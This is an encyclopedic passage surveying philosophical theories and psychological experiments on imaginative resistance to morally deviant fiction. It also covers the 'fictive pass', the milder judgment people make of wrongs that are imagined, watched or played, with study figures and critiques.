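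But "that's all" cannot be a general rule about fiction, because readers often add unstated facts. In Stear's example, Denise goes to bed with a strong headache, and three days later her family bury her beside the old church, which the author calls the proper thing to do. Readers assume that Denise died, although the text doesn't mention it, so they don't conclude that the author approves of burying people alive. Her death is the sort of basic fact that makes the verdict true. Weatherson still has to explain why readers may use an unstated fact to justify what Denise's family did, but not what Giselda did.

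Stear's own answer is that a verdict fails when its grounds are both inadequate and exhaustive. Grounds are inadequate if they do not make the verdict true, and exhaustive if the best interpretation of the work leaves no room for further grounds that would. In the Giselda sentence, the words "after all, it was a girl" present the baby's sex as the entire reason, but in Denise's case nothing suggests that the author has given all the facts. Stear's non-moral parallel is a sentence saying that the trees of Sussex were in luxuriant green leaf because, after all, it was late autumn. This sentence also jars, though it is not repugnant and it is possible for trees to come into leaf in autumn.

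Stock later gave a different explanation. In 2017 she wrote that novels such as *Uncle Tom's Cabin* invite readers to conclude that the events depicted would be wrong if they were real. On this account, readers take the Giselda sentence as the same kind of invitation and decline it because they already believe the opposite. Resistance is then a refusal to believe something about the real world, which is quite close to Gendler's view.

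Cain Todd goes further than Stock did in 2005, arguing that whether people can imagine a deviant claim depends on what they already think. Someone for whom murder is bad by definition will find a "good murder" incoherent in any story, while someone with a looser concept may be able to imagine one. Todd finds this neither puzzling nor evidence of a limit on authors. A reader who refused to accept that the pig in *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* wants the diners to eat it would show a poor grasp of fiction, and the refusal would not be a flaw in the book. He adds that hardly any real novel contains a sentence like Walton's. Edmund Dain has since defended eliminativism too.

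But readers with flexible views also resist. Anyone who accepts Stear's longer version, in which Giselda saves her daughter from sexual slavery, evidently does not believe that killing a baby girl is always wrong. The same reader still balks at the original sentence, so a rigid principle can't be the cause. Stear also finds Todd's argument about authority circular, because Todd assumes that authors cannot fail in order to reject the idea that they sometimes do.

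Todd's complaint about the examples is harder to dismiss. He reports that his first instinct on reading the Giselda sentence was to look for a context that would make sense of it. Readers would naturally do the same with the first line of a novel. Stear compares the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, where Dickens calls the same period the best of times and the worst of times and then explains himself. Stear grants that resistance should weaken whenever readers have reason to expect an explanation, and a one-sentence example gives them little evidence of whether one is coming.

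### Breakdowns in conversation

All of the explanations so far attribute resistance to what the sentence states or to how readers relate to it. Nanay (2010), in *Imaginative Resistance and Conversational Implicature*, argues that it comes from the fact that someone is saying the sentence. He draws on Paul Grice's account of how people convey more than they say. In Grice's example, someone is asked how a friend is getting on at the bank and answers, "He likes his colleagues and he hasn't been to prison yet." The remark about prison seems irrelevant, but the listener assumes that the speaker is still cooperating and works out that the speaker thinks the friend might steal.

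Nanay thinks readers start with the same reasoning. They assume the author is cooperating, at least by telling a story they can follow. The Giselda sentence seems to violate this assumption, so they ask what the author meant. Because the author is not part of the fictional world, thinking about her takes their attention off the story, and they experience this as the jolt that Gendler called pop-out.

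This account explains some things that the others leave aside. If a character called Bill says that Giselda did right, readers wonder what Bill means, but they stay in the story because Bill is part of it. The events in *The Tower of Goldbach* are impossible, but they cause no jolt because the author never seems to be saying something she can't mean. Yablo's story does cause one, because the leaf is jagged in one sentence and an oval in the next. Nanay also observes that people rarely experience pop-out in the cinema, and suggests that this is because characters speak in films and authors seldom do. Walton's picture titled "Shame!" fits this well, since the artist addresses the viewer in words only in the title.

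Nanay's conversational account has difficulty with a Nazi novelist who sincerely presents Nazi values as true within the novel. Franzén points out that such an author is being perfectly cooperative, yet readers would still resist. Nanay aimed to explain why engagement breaks off, and he doubts whether the fictionality puzzle is a real puzzle. He could say that readers still stop to ask whether the novelist can mean it. But they continue to reject the novel's moral claims after establishing that he does. The conversational account therefore explains the initial break in engagement better than the resistance that continues after it.

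### Sentiment, evidence and live options

Franzén returns to Hume's remark that readers can enter into strange opinions but can hardly change their feelings. His first premise is that people leave many of their beliefs behind when they enter a story but take their feelings with them. This premise doesn't explain resistance by itself, because readers disapprove of massacres but readily accept that one takes place in a novel. So he adds a second premise, that our feelings determine which things are cruel, beautiful or right, much as a person's palate determines what is tasty to that person. On this view, our feelings determine whether a massacre was right but not whether it took place.

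Franzén formalizes the idea by evaluating each sentence at a world *w* and a sensibility *s*, a complete set of verdicts on what is good, cruel, beautiful and so on. "In the story, P" is true at *w* and *s* if and only if P is true at *w′* and *s* for every world *w′* that fits the story. The words "in the story" replace the real world with the story's worlds but leave *s* the same. Craig shoots Jack and Jill in all of those worlds, and judged by the reader's own sensibility, he does not do the right thing in any of them.

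In *Fiction and Imaginative Resistance*, the philosopher Ronald de Sousa (2009) suggests that feelings should stay fixed because people imagine situations partly to find out how they would feel about them. Anyone who dropped their attitudes at the outset would not find this out. A woman imagining life in another city, for example, wants to know whether she would be lonely there, not whether a more cheerful person would be.

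Many philosophers will reject Franzén's second premise because they think moral facts do not depend on anyone's feelings. He admits that the premise is controversial but defends it by pointing to what it explains. He adds that it can take several forms, so relativists, subjectivists and expressivists could all use his account. The account also leaves out some of Weatherson's cases, such as a community where "cat" means dog and nobody has ever noticed. Franzén replies that such stories are odd to imagine, but that it is less obvious that their author fails to make them true.

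Bradford Skow's 2022 paper offers a solution to the fictionality puzzle that relies on evidence and needs no theory of what morality is. Readers normally trust an author about what happens in a story. But the reason given for Giselda's act, that the baby was a girl, is itself strong evidence that she did wrong, so it undermines their trust in the author's verdict. One objection is that authors often overcome strong evidence. If a man falls from an aeroplane without a parachute and the author writes that he got up and walked away, readers believe it. Skow could answer that readers have only the author's word for whether the man lived, but can judge Giselda for themselves from the same facts the author has. His earlier proposal, that readers resist only when the question of right and wrong is salient to them, helps explain why they don't check every verdict this way.

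Adam Green (2024) compares resistance with moral dumbfounding, in which people are certain that something is wrong but cannot say why. He thinks both occur because people decline to treat what their moral community finds unacceptable as open for discussion, even in fiction. When asked whether Giselda was right, they reaffirm the norm against considering such questions. If so, resistance should be strongest to whatever a community regards as indefensible. Green's explanation fits Giselda well, but it doesn't fit Lucy, whose behaviour anybody would be willing to discuss, or the comedian with the feeble joke about the cow.

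*Real Moral Options and Imaginative Resistance* (2026) distinguishes between how far an outlook departs from the reader's own morality and whether the reader sees it as a "live option", something that people might really adopt. Readers accept the moral world of the *Iliad* fairly easily, but they strongly resist a contemporary story that presents racism or Russian imperial aggression as justified. The reason may be that they don't see Homer's morality as a live option, rather than that it is closer to their own. This explanation is plausible for Homer but harder to apply to Craig, because no one is tempted by the view that drivers may shoot people who hold up the traffic, and readers still resist it. However, the paper claims only that live options are part of the explanation, so readers could resist the Craig story for other reasons.

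Another essay, *Philosophy Learns from Performance* (2024), explains actors' reluctance to perform certain scenes through the ethics of care, an approach to morality centred on relationships and people's needs. It then extends this explanation to resistance outside the theatre. Actors are a useful comparison because they are clearly able to say the lines.

Tuna, in *Recovering Fictional Content and Emotional Engagements with Fiction*, argues that cantians and wontians are describing two different ways of imagining. In *panoramic* imagining, a person takes in everything that is true in the story and checks that it fits together, much as people do with their beliefs. In *selective* imagining, the person attends to some parts and ignores the rest. Her example is *Game of Thrones*, in which Khal Drogo repeatedly rapes his wife Daenerys, and the audience is later meant to imagine that he deserves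 her love. Viewers cannot imagine this panoramically, because nothing in the story would make him deserving. They could imagine it selectively, by dwelling on his declarations of love and not thinking about the rapes. Tuna thinks they don't want to, because it feels like becoming someone who sees things that way, and that they protect themselves with disgust.

This makes each camp partly right, but it also means that selective imagining no longer shows what is true in the story. Tuna accepts that a selective reader builds a personal version of the fiction, and she thinks that in nonsense such as Lewis Carroll's *The Hunting of the Snark* there may be nothing else to build. But *Game of Thrones* is not nonsense, so a viewer who comes to feel that Drogo deserves Daenerys by forgetting what he did to her has not learned that this is true in the story.

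### When the context or the genre changes

If an author adds to Craig's story that Jack and Jill were about to open fire on the other drivers, nearly every explanation predicts that the resistance will disappear. The added fact supports the shooting, the moral system returns a different verdict, the evidence favours Craig, and readers needn't fear exporting the idea that one may defend others. Showing that added facts remove the resistance therefore does little to decide between the theories.

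The explanations differ over cases where the facts stay the same and only the kind of story changes. Suppose someone retells the killing as an ancient myth, in which a traveller strikes down two people quarrelling on the road and the narrator praises him for it. Walton, Yablo and Currie give little reason to expect a difference, because readers have the same sense of what rightness depends on, the same reactions and the same desires. Weatherson's principle also predicts that the verdict will fail, although he concedes that authors of longer works may be able to cancel some of the usual dependences. Stear is more permissive. He thinks genre helps determine what counts as adequate support in a story, and he sees no objection to "morality fiction", in which an author changes the moral laws as a science fiction writer changes the physical ones.

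Gendler predicts much less resistance to the myth, because she confines her explanation to realistic fiction, from which readers expect to export claims to the real world. Nanay objects that the boundary between realistic and other fiction is unclear, since Boris Vian's novel *L'Écume des jours* starts out realistic and gradually becomes less so. He also objects that readers sometimes resist a sentence even in a surreal book. In his account, readers expect an author to cooperate in every genre but are less strict about it in some, so a surrealist should still startle them sometimes, though less often than a realist.

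Weinberg later revised the account he had given with Meskin so that recognising a genre can temporarily disconnect the moral judgment system. Liao goes further, giving genre the main role. His 2016 essay *Imaginative Resistance, Narrative Engagement, Genre* accepts that real-world norms limit what people imagine by default, but argues that genre can lift this limit. Each genre has conventions about which claims can be true in its stories, and readers expect stories to follow them. A moral judgment that breaks the conventions of a realistic novel may be acceptable in a Greek or Aztec myth.

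If Green or the 2026 paper is right, readers' resistance to a myth depends on its distance from us. They should resist less when no one around them holds the myth's outlook, and more again if a current political movement adopts the myth as its charter. Liao's account gives no obvious reason for resistance to return, since the genre would be the same.

Franzén doubts that readers of a myth have accepted the verdict. Someone watching a cat eat may say that the cat food is really tasty, and everyone understands this to mean tasty to the cat. Readers who say that the traveller did the right thing may likewise be reporting Zeus's view. Franzén allows that in some myths a god's approval actually makes an act right, and that it would count against his theory if readers very commonly set their own feelings aside in this way. Liao and Franzén can therefore both expect readers to answer "yes" when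 asked whether the traveller did the right thing in the story. Distinguishing between their explanations would require finding out whose verdict the readers thought they were giving.

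## Experiments on imaginative resistance

### Police dramas and Aztec myths

Liao tested the idea about myths before writing his 2016 essay. In *Empirically Investigating Imaginative Resistance*, Liao, Strohminger and Sripada (2014) presented two versions of much the same story, one as a police drama and one as a myth, and asked people whether a mother in the story did the right thing. They also wanted to answer eliminativists such as Todd.

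Thirty Americans recruited online read two versions of a story, one a police drama and the other a myth. In the police drama, a preacher in Texas in 2010 announces that the almighty wants the youngest girl sacrificed to bring back the light, and a woman named Mary reluctantly gives him her newborn daughter. In the myth, a high priest in the valley of Mexico announces that the gods want the youngest girl sacrificed to renew the sun, and a woman named Ixchel gives him hers. Participants then rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree): that the mother did the right thing in the world of the story, and that she believed she was doing the right thing.

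Participants rated Mary 3.03 on average for doing the right thing and Ixchel 4.17, a large effect by the usual conventions (r = 0.54, where 0 is no effect and 1 is the maximum). They rated the two mothers about the same on belief, 5.60 and 5.93, so they weren't confusing what a mother thought with what was right. Ordinary people do resist, but less when the story is a myth. Still, 4.17 is barely above the midpoint of the scale, and the ratings varied widely (a standard deviation of 2.4). Many participants evidently didn't accept that Ixchel did right either.

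The two stories also differ in more than genre. A referee pointed out that one is set long ago in Mexico and the other in present-day Texas, and Liao and his co-authors replied that time and place are part of what makes a genre. More seriously, readers of a creation myth will probably assume that the gods exist and that the sun depends on the sacrifice, while readers of a police drama will assume that the preacher is deluded. They would then think that Ixchel gave up her daughter to save everyone and that Mary gave up hers for nothing. Weatherson's principle predicts the same result, because the myth supplies a fact that could make the sacrifice right. A better test would state in both versions whether the light came back.

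Mark Phelan later repeated the experiment for the X-Phi Replicability Project, in which 20 teams reran 40 studies from experimental philosophy. *Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, by Cova, Strickland and colleagues, lists his replication as successful, along with about 70% of the total. That is reassuring for a result from 30 people, especially since the project picked the study at random. But the teams followed the original designs as closely as they could, so the successful replication doesn't show whether genre or the assumed facts produced the result.

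In their other study, Liao and colleagues gave 107 students at the University of Michigan a story modelled on the myth of Persephone. Hippolytos loves Larisa and tricks her into eating a mint leaf that binds her to him for eternity. Her mother appeals to Zeus, who declares the trick just. Students who disagreed more strongly with Zeus found it harder to imagine that the trick was okay (r = 0.39) and to accept that it was right in the fictional world (r = 0.50). The researchers also asked 33 students how well they knew Greek mythology. Those who knew it better found both easier (r = 0.54 for imagining and 0.52 for accepting). With so few students, though, a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.7.

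Liao and his co-authors suggest that students who knew the myths were more willing to accept that, in such a story, whatever Zeus declares to be just is just. Franzén could reply that these students were only reporting Zeus's ruling. The police and Aztec experiment included a question about what the mother believed to check for this kind of confusion, but the Hippolytos questionnaire had no similar check.

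The students' answers about imagining and about truth in the story tended to go together, although the paper gives no correlation between them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites this finding against Walton, who separates the imaginative puzzle from the fictionality puzzle. This is weak evidence against him, because distinct things can go together, as height and weight do.

If knowing a genre makes its morals easier to accept, well-read people should resist less. Black, Capps and Barnes (2018) examined this by testing how many authors people recognised in seven genres. According to Stuart's summary in *Experimental philosophy of imagination and creativity*, people more familiar with literature showed less resistance, especially if they knew science fiction, fantasy or contemporary fiction, while those who preferred romance and mystery tended to show more. Well-read people also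 resisted non-moral claims less, which looks more like general flexibility than knowledge of which morals belong in which genre.

The direction of influence is also unclear, because people who imagine strange things easily may read more science fiction as a result. In 2021 Black and Barnes assigned people to watch either science fiction or realistic television and then measured their creativity and moral imagination. According to OnFiction (2025), a blog on the psychology of fiction, the study had 221 participants, and the two groups did equally well on average. Within the science fiction group, those who were more engaged scored higher, but the experimenters did not control engagement. Watching a little television is much less exposure than years of reading, so a long-term effect remains possible.

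### Wrong or merely strange

People might find a world in which Giselda did right hard to imagine simply because it is very unlike ours, rather than because it is immoral by our standards. In *Impossible or improbable* (2016), the psychologists Jennifer Barnes and Jessica Black had people rate how easily they could imagine worlds with unlikely events, worlds with a different morality, and worlds with a contradiction. Participants found the morally deviant worlds harder to imagine than the unlikely ones but easier than the contradictory ones.

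Participants also had to classify each world as either improbable or impossible. A significant majority called the morally deviant worlds improbable, although those who gave them the maximum rating for difficulty of imagining called them impossible. A strict cantian would expect nearly everyone to be unable to imagine these worlds, but most participants seem to have found it difficult rather than impossible.

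Another result challenges Gendler's use of *The Tower of Goldbach* to show that readers can imagine impossible things. In *Empirically investigating imaginative resistance*, a 2019 blog post about her laboratory's work, Black reports that people find the story's contradiction about five and seven at least as hard to imagine as Giselda being right. Gendler could fairly object that a bare statement of the contradiction leaves out the story, which is supposed to help readers imagine it.

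*The Content-Dependence of Imaginative Resistance*, by Kim, Kneer and Stuart, is the most thorough attempt to separate the effect of morality from that of strangeness. They recruited 1,216 Americans online and kept 845 after excluding people who failed an attention check, rushed or otherwise didn't qualify. Each participant read one of six scenarios. Three made a claim about value (one moral, one about humour, one about beauty) and three made a factual claim. Each claim was written in four strengths. In the scenario about beauty, Picasso's greatest student leaves behind a single canvas, painted edge to edge in the yellow of the McDonald's arches. Depending on the version, the text describes it as somewhat beautiful, beautiful, very beautiful, or without doubt one of the most beautiful works ever made.

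Participants first answered three questions about how weird the claim was: how unusual it would be, how different from ours a world would have to be for it to be true, and how surprised they would be to learn that it was true in our world. Kim and colleagues averaged the answers into a weirdness score. Participants then rated whether the claim was true in the fiction, how difficult it was to imagine, and to what extent it could be imagined.

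| Rating | Variation explained by weirdness | Further variation explained by value or fact |
|---|---|---|
| True in the fiction | 6.1% | 13.2% |
| Difficult to imagine | 27.0% | 1.9% |
| Possible to imagine | 24.2% | 2.6% |

Weirdness largely predicts whether people find a claim hard to imagine, and knowing whether the claim is about value adds little. The reverse is true of whether people accept a claim as true in the story. They were less willing to accept claims about value, even though they had rated the factual claims as weirder on average (5.31 against 4.77 out of 7). When the researchers compared only claims of similar weirdness, the difference between value and fact was no longer significant for ratings of difficulty or possibility, but it remained for ratings of truth. Stuart's later survey therefore overstates the result when it says that the difference disappeared once the team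 had controlled for weirdness.

These results suggest that the imaginative puzzle, at least as philosophers usually state it, is partly a mistake. People seem to have trouble imagining very strange things, which deviant values often are, but no special trouble imagining deviant values. The fictionality puzzle remains, and it applies to jokes and paintings as well as to murder. This favours Walton's view that the fictionality puzzle is the more interesting of the two. It also fits explanations that cover every kind of value, such as Yablo's and Franzén's, better than Gendler's, which relies on people's fear of exporting bad morals from fiction, because people have no similar fear of adopting a story's taste in paintings.

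The finding need not conflict with the results from the Michigan students, for whom imagining and accepting went together. Liao and colleagues compared different readers of one story, whereas Kim, Kneer and Stuart compared different claims. A reader who hates what Hippolytos did may have trouble with both imagining and accepting, even if claims about value are hard to accept but not especially hard to imagine.

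Only one of the six scenarios was about morals, so the experiment is better evidence about value in general than about morality. The weirdness score may also be too similar to what it is meant to explain, since saying that a world with a beautiful yellow canvas would have to be completely different from ours is close to saying that it is difficult to imagine. The researchers thought the correlations between weirdness and the other ratings (0.52 at most) were too low for this to be a concern, but everyone answered the weirdness questions first, which could have influenced their later answers.

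### Who resists

Black says that if you explain imaginative resistance to a group using the Giselda sentence, the answers range from "I can imagine anything" to "I don't want to even think about it!" To measure this variation, she and Barnes introduced the Imaginative Resistance Scale in *Measuring the unimaginable* (2017). The scale is a questionnaire about people's own reactions to fiction that portrays deviant moralities. Its items are highly consistent with one another, with a reliability of 0.92 out of a possible 1. In a second study, scores helped predict how easily people could imagine scenarios designed to provoke resistance, even after controlling for gender, politics and three related measures.

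People who are easily disgusted resist more on both the scale and the scenarios. Resistance is more strongly linked to concern for moral purity, the idea that some acts are degrading or contaminating. Black describes the correlation between purity and the scale as moderate to strong across many samples, several of them unpublished at the time. She and Barnes had expected this because they suspected that resistance comes partly from a fear of moral contagion, which is close to Gendler's account. But squeamish people may dislike such stories without fearing any effect on their morals.

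Black's laboratory ran two experiments to test whether fear of contagion causes imaginative resistance. In one, questions about the risk of catching an infectious disease, hidden in a numeracy test, made men resist deviant scenarios more and women resist them less. In the other, rating cleaning products made women resist less and had no effect on men. Black reasonably draws no conclusion from these results. If fear of contagion were an important cause of resistance, thinking about disease should not have pushed men and women in opposite directions.

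The scale may also measure something broader than imaginative resistance. Wylie and Gantman (2023), in *People are curious about immoral and morally ambiguous others*, used three of its items and quote one, which asks whether the reader would be uncomfortable with a book whose protagonist "thought it was okay to kill people". The item is about what a character believes, which readers can accept without resistance, as they did with Mary. Somebody could agree strongly with the item because they dislike violent books, yet have no particular problem with Giselda. The scale predicts ratings of deviant scenarios, which shows that it is related to imaginative resistance but not that it measures the same thing.

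Wylie and Gantman included the items in a study of curiosity to test whether people who resist are less interested in bad people. Among 305 participants, resistance correlated at −0.30 with morbid curiosity, the attraction to dark or dangerous things. This relationship is modest, with about 9% of the variation shared. Participants also chose whether to learn more about someone good, bad, average or morally ambiguous, and rated how curious they were about the person. Those high in resistance were more curious than others about good and average people, but no more curious about bad or ambiguous ones. So they lacked extra interest in bad people more than they avoided them.

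Participants in that task believed they were reading about real people under changed names. If a scale for resistance to fiction also predicts which real people participants want to know about, it probably measures a general attitude to immorality. Black has suggested widening the definition of imaginative resistance to include reluctance to engage with immoral content that the story condemns. She stopped watching *Breaking Bad* after six episodes, although she knew that its makers were not endorsing Walter White. The wider definition would fit the scale better, but it would leave out the original philosophical puzzle of why authors sometimes can't make a claim true in a story just by stating it.

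That failure is easier to see in *Emotion in Imaginative Resistance* (Campbell, Kidder and colleagues, 2021), which reports three studies with 176, 167 and 210 participants. People read stories that contained no harm, a harmful act, or a harmful act with a statement that it was morally justified. Participants resisted the idea that the act was acceptable in the world of the story, whether or not the author said it was justified. They did not resist imagining that the perpetrator thought it acceptable. Of all the experiments, these come closest to testing Weatherson's story about Craig, and readers resisted the author's moral claim much as philosophers had predicted.

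In Campbell and colleagues' second study, resistance was greatest among people who felt worse when they imagined the harm and who also scored low on trait measures of either anxiety or psychopathy. The same pattern appeared in the third study, with harms ranging from hurt feelings to killing. The psychopathy result is easy to understand, since callous people have less reason to object. The anxiety result is more surprising, since one might expect anxious people to guard themselves more carefully against a nasty idea. Perhaps people who are often anxious learn not to treat a bad feeling as a sign that something is wrong.

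The link between negative feeling and resistance supports Franzén's explanation, but some participants may have felt bad because they were being asked to accept something they rejected. The evidence would be stronger if the experimenters had changed how people felt and then found a change in their resistance.

### Unable or unwilling

Most of these studies ask people how difficult they find it to imagine something, which does little to settle whether readers are unable or unwilling to imagine it. Someone who refuses to picture Giselda's world can't know whether they could have done it, and may well report that it was very difficult, while someone who tries and fails may say that they didn't want to.

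In two large studies, Black's laboratory asked people separately how willing and how able they were to imagine different scenarios. People said they were less willing than able to imagine morally deviant scenarios, but just as willing as able to imagine fantasy worlds. This seems to be good evidence for wontians such as Gendler, who attribute resistance to unwillingness. But the gap was nearly as large for dystopian worlds, such as Mahtani's England with wolves roaming the towns. Black speculates that this is because the breakdown of society has moral implications. A simpler explanation is that people would rather not imagine unpleasant things. If so, the gap for morally deviant scenarios such as Giselda's may be partly what Nolan calls mundane resistance.

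Another way around the problem is to give people a writing task. In *Morality and the imagination*, Black and Barnes (2020) asked each participant to describe a fantastical world, a dystopian world and a morally deviant world in which the Giselda sentence was true, inventing any circumstances they liked. Participants wrote more about the deviant world than about the others, but were more likely to say afterwards that they had failed to describe a world in which the claim was true.

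This is harder for a wontian to explain, because unwilling people would be expected to write less or give up, and these participants put in extra work. It is also a problem for Stock's 2005 view that readers fail because they lack a context, since these participants could supply one themselves. Stear's account does better, because anyone who invents a tyranny from which Giselda is saving her daughter has changed the reason for the killing. Participants who noticed this would write at length and still conclude that they hadn't done what was asked. However, participants judged their own success, and some may have been reluctant to tell a researcher that they had made up a world where killing baby girls is right.

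Almost all the stories in these experiments are a paragraph long or less. Liao and colleagues deliberately avoided sentences like Walton's because doubters such as Todd find them artificial. As a result, their stories never state the deviant claim in the author's own voice, so they test the author's authority less directly. Experiments that include an explicit verdict test it more directly, but they use material that readers seldom encounter.

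Very short stories also give readers little choice about how to interpret a verdict. According to Stuart, a survey by Altshuler and Maier (2022) found that people handled such passages by attributing the verdict either to a character or to a narrator whom the text never mentions. A long novel has many more characters who could hold that view, and it gives readers many more pages in which to work out what the author thinks. Readers may therefore resist whole books less often than the experiments suggest, or they may resist by not finishing them.

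The experimenters' experience supports Todd's claim that explicit verdicts of this kind are rare in real fiction. Black spent hours looking for short published passages in which a story explicitly presents something immoral as right. She found that even Cormac McCarthy's *Blood Meridian* makes no such claim. The only passage she found that was explicit enough to use came from Haruki Murakami's *1Q84*.

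## How people judge wrongs that are imagined, watched or played

Black had trouble finding stories that declare a murder right, but many stories contain a murder, and people seldom think badly of anyone for watching one. The *fictive pass* is the milder moral judgment people make of an act when someone imagines, watches or plays it instead of doing it. *Imagining wrong* (Sabo and Giner-Sorolla, 2017) introduced the term and reported the main experiments on it.

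The fictive pass is a fact about how people judge, possibly mistakenly, whereas fictional license concerns what really is permissible. The fictive pass also differs from *moral licensing*, in which earlier good conduct makes people feel free to behave worse. For example, a man who has given blood may feel entitled to be rude to a waiter later that day. A player who shoots pedestrians in a video game needs no earlier good deed for others to excuse him. The terms are easy to confuse because Thompson, Teasdale and colleagues (2023), in *Does believing something to be fiction allow a form of moral licencing*, describe the fictive pass as analogous to moral licensing and then use both names for the same result, even though their participants watched a film about a murderer without having done anything good first.

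### Harm and bodily taboos

Sabo and Giner-Sorolla suspected that people excuse fictional violence more readily than fictional sex. They mention the video game *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas*, in which players deal drugs and kill people. Most major retailers eventually withdrew the 2005 Windows version because of a sex scene rather than the drugs or the killing. Players had found the deleted, poorly animated scene in the game's code, and it let their fully clothed characters have consensual sex.

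The researchers tested the idea by comparing two kinds of wrong. Harm violations injure other people or infringe their rights. Purity violations break norms about the body without hurting anyone else, as when adult siblings agree to have sex.

In the first experiment, 250 psychology students at an English university each judged nine people in nine short stories. In one story, Janice puts false information on her CV and gets a job ahead of better-qualified candidates. In another version she only imagines doing this and getting the job, and in a third she watches it in a film. Students condemned harmful acts less when the person had only imagined or watched them. For purity violations, the reduction was smaller or absent. The experiment also included acts that are revolting but barely immoral, such as eating spoiled food. Students rated the wrongness of these acts at only 2.90 out of 7 on average,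 and fiction did little to reduce that rating.

The other four experiments recruited Americans online. Each participant read only one story, so none could compare a real version with a fictional one. The article's abstract gives the sample sizes as 375, 321, 348 and 484, but its methods section lists the first as 357. In the second experiment, a student with a piercing gun either pierces the ears of people who have passed out drunk or gives genital piercings to anyone at a party who wants one. In the third and fourth, a character called Sam either wrongs someone, for example by shouting at his girlfriend for not putting on make-up, or does something bizarre in private, such as having sex with a dead chicken before cooking it. In the fifth, the harmful acts were punching a man and loudly mocking a woman's weight, and the impure acts were another act involving a chicken and belonging to a society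 whose members agree to eat one another after death. In the fictional versions, the main character imagined the act, watched it in a film or performed it in a video game. The second experiment had no imagined version.

Sabo (2016), in *The fictive pass asymmetry*, the doctoral thesis behind the article, gives the average condemnation on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Harm, real | Harm, fictional | Purity, real | Purity, fictional | Effect size |
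|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 5.46 | 3.25 | 2.77 | 2.66 | 0.11 |
| Third | 5.00 | 3.39 | 4.00 | 3.49 | 0.02 |
| Fourth | 5.57 | 2.61 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.07 |
| Fifth | 5.25 | 2.04 | 4.12 | 2.98 | 0.09 |

The effect size here, partial eta squared, is roughly the share of otherwise unexplained variation in ratings that comes from fiction improving the ratings of one kind of wrong more than those of the other.

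Fiction reduced condemnation of harm more than condemnation of impurity in all four experiments. The second experiment is the weakest evidence because participants saw little wrong with consensual piercing to begin with, which left little condemnation for fiction to reduce. When the researchers excluded everyone who scored below 2, the effect size fell from 0.11 to 0.05. The fourth and fifth experiments don't have this problem. In both, participants judged harm to be worse than impurity when the acts were real, but less bad than impurity when they were fictional. This reversal could not happen if fiction reduced every judgment by the same proportion.

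People also judge purity violations less harshly when they are imagined, watched or played, but the difference is smaller than for harm. Pooling the last three experiments with a similar one from the article's supplement, Sabo found an average drop of 2.83 points for harm and 0.88 for purity. For harm, the drop was 3.11 points when the person watched a film, 2.72 when they played a game and 1.87 when they only imagined the act. Perhaps the drop was smallest for imagined acts because people hold others more responsible for their own daydreams than for a film somebody else wrote, although players also choose what their characters do, and the drop for games was nearly as large as for films.

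From the third experiment on, each result depends on just two harmful acts and two impure ones, and one of the impure acts, sex with a frozen chicken, is rare in films. An earlier experiment in Sabo's thesis used material closer to real films and games. Its 431 participants judged violent acts, such as deliberately running over a pedestrian, or sexual ones, such as rubbing against strangers on a crowded train. Fiction lowered condemnation from 6.22 to 4.43 for the violent acts and from 5.85 to 4.92 for the sexual ones. This gap between the two reductions is smaller than in the later experiments, possibly because some of the sexual acts also had victims.

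Badly matched stories can exaggerate a difference between harm and purity. *Reexamining different roles of intent across moral domains* (2026) examines this problem for a related finding, that people give less weight to intent when judging impure acts than when judging harmful ones. It concludes that the choice of stories explains part of that difference but not all. The same may well be true of the fictive pass, but there are too few stories to tell. The participants were also all British or American, and Sabo and Giner-Sorolla point out that Scandinavian film ratings give more weight to violence, relative to sex, than American ones do.

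A finding by Rottman and Young (2019) may help explain why people excuse fictional impurity less than fictional harm. In three studies with 426 adults, they varied how often or how much someone did a wrong, for example "occasionally" or "regularly". This strongly affected how wrong people thought a harmful act was, but affected their judgments of impure acts considerably less. If a little impurity seems nearly as bad as a lot, then impurity that exists only on a screen may still seem bad.

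### Anger, disgust and character

Anger followed the same pattern as condemnation. In the pooled experiments, it fell by 1.27 points when a harmful act was made fictional, but by only 0.16 when an impure act was. Disgust fell more evenly, by 0.62 for harm and 0.37 for impurity. Someone who learns that Sam shouts at a girlfriend only in a video game may therefore stop being angry with him but still find him somewhat disgusting.

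Sabo and Giner-Sorolla expected disgust to change less than anger, because earlier research found that excuses reduce anger more easily. But fiction did reduce disgust in some of the experiments. The English students felt less disgust about fictional acts of both kinds. In the fifth experiment, disgust fell by 0.90 points for harm and 0.84 for impurity. The article describes both of these drops as non-significant, although they were significant in the thesis's tests. It is safer to conclude that fiction reduces disgust about equally for both kinds of act.

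Sabo and Giner-Sorolla propose that people excuse harmful acts in fiction more readily than impure ones because they condemn harm mainly for what it does to the victim, and impurity mainly for what it reveals about the person. Fiction removes the victim, but choosing to imagine or play an act may reveal as much about a person as doing it. Uhlmann and Zhu had already shown in *Acts, Persons, and Intuitions* that judgments of an act can differ from judgments of the person who does it. Their participants thought a harmless but offensive act was less immoral than a harmful one, yet a clearer sign of bad character.

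The fourth experiment tested the explanation by asking whether Sam was a bad person and whether such films, games or thoughts would make him worse. The second question reflects an old worry found in the Hays Code, Hollywood's 1930 rules on film content, which warned that films could corrupt their audiences and inspire imitation. Both judgments helped explain the difference between harm and purity. Once the researchers took them into account, whether an impure act was real or fictional made no further difference to how much people condemned it. For a harmful act, it still made a difference of 1.28 points, presumably because nobody had been hurt in the fictional version.

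In the fifth experiment, participants rated Sam on specific traits, and the researchers concluded that impure fiction makes its consumer seem both more abnormal and more immoral than harmful fiction does. The averages in Sabo's thesis support only the claim about abnormality. Participants rated Sam as more abnormal for consuming impure fiction (4.42) than harmful fiction (2.66). But on traits such as warmth, fairness and loyalty, where higher scores were worse, they rated him slightly worse for harmful fiction (5.17) than for impure fiction (4.85). The way these ratings changed between reality and fiction does fit the explanation. Participants rated Sam better when he only imagined, watched or played at hurting someone (5.17) than when he really did it (6.10). Their ratings for impure acts were almost the same in fiction (4.85) and reality (4.71).

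The fifth experiment also tested whether people suspect that those who consume impure fiction want to do the real thing. Participants thought that someone who watched or imagined an act had less desire to do it than someone who did it. But the gap was about two points for both harmful and impure acts, so suspected desire cannot explain why fiction softens judgments of harm more than judgments of impurity.

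A study by Chakroff, Russell and colleagues (2017) also supports the role of character. People expected someone who had done something impure to become more harmful than before, but did not expect this of someone who had already done harm. An observer who reasons this way might see a taste for impure fiction as a warning that the person will treat others badly.

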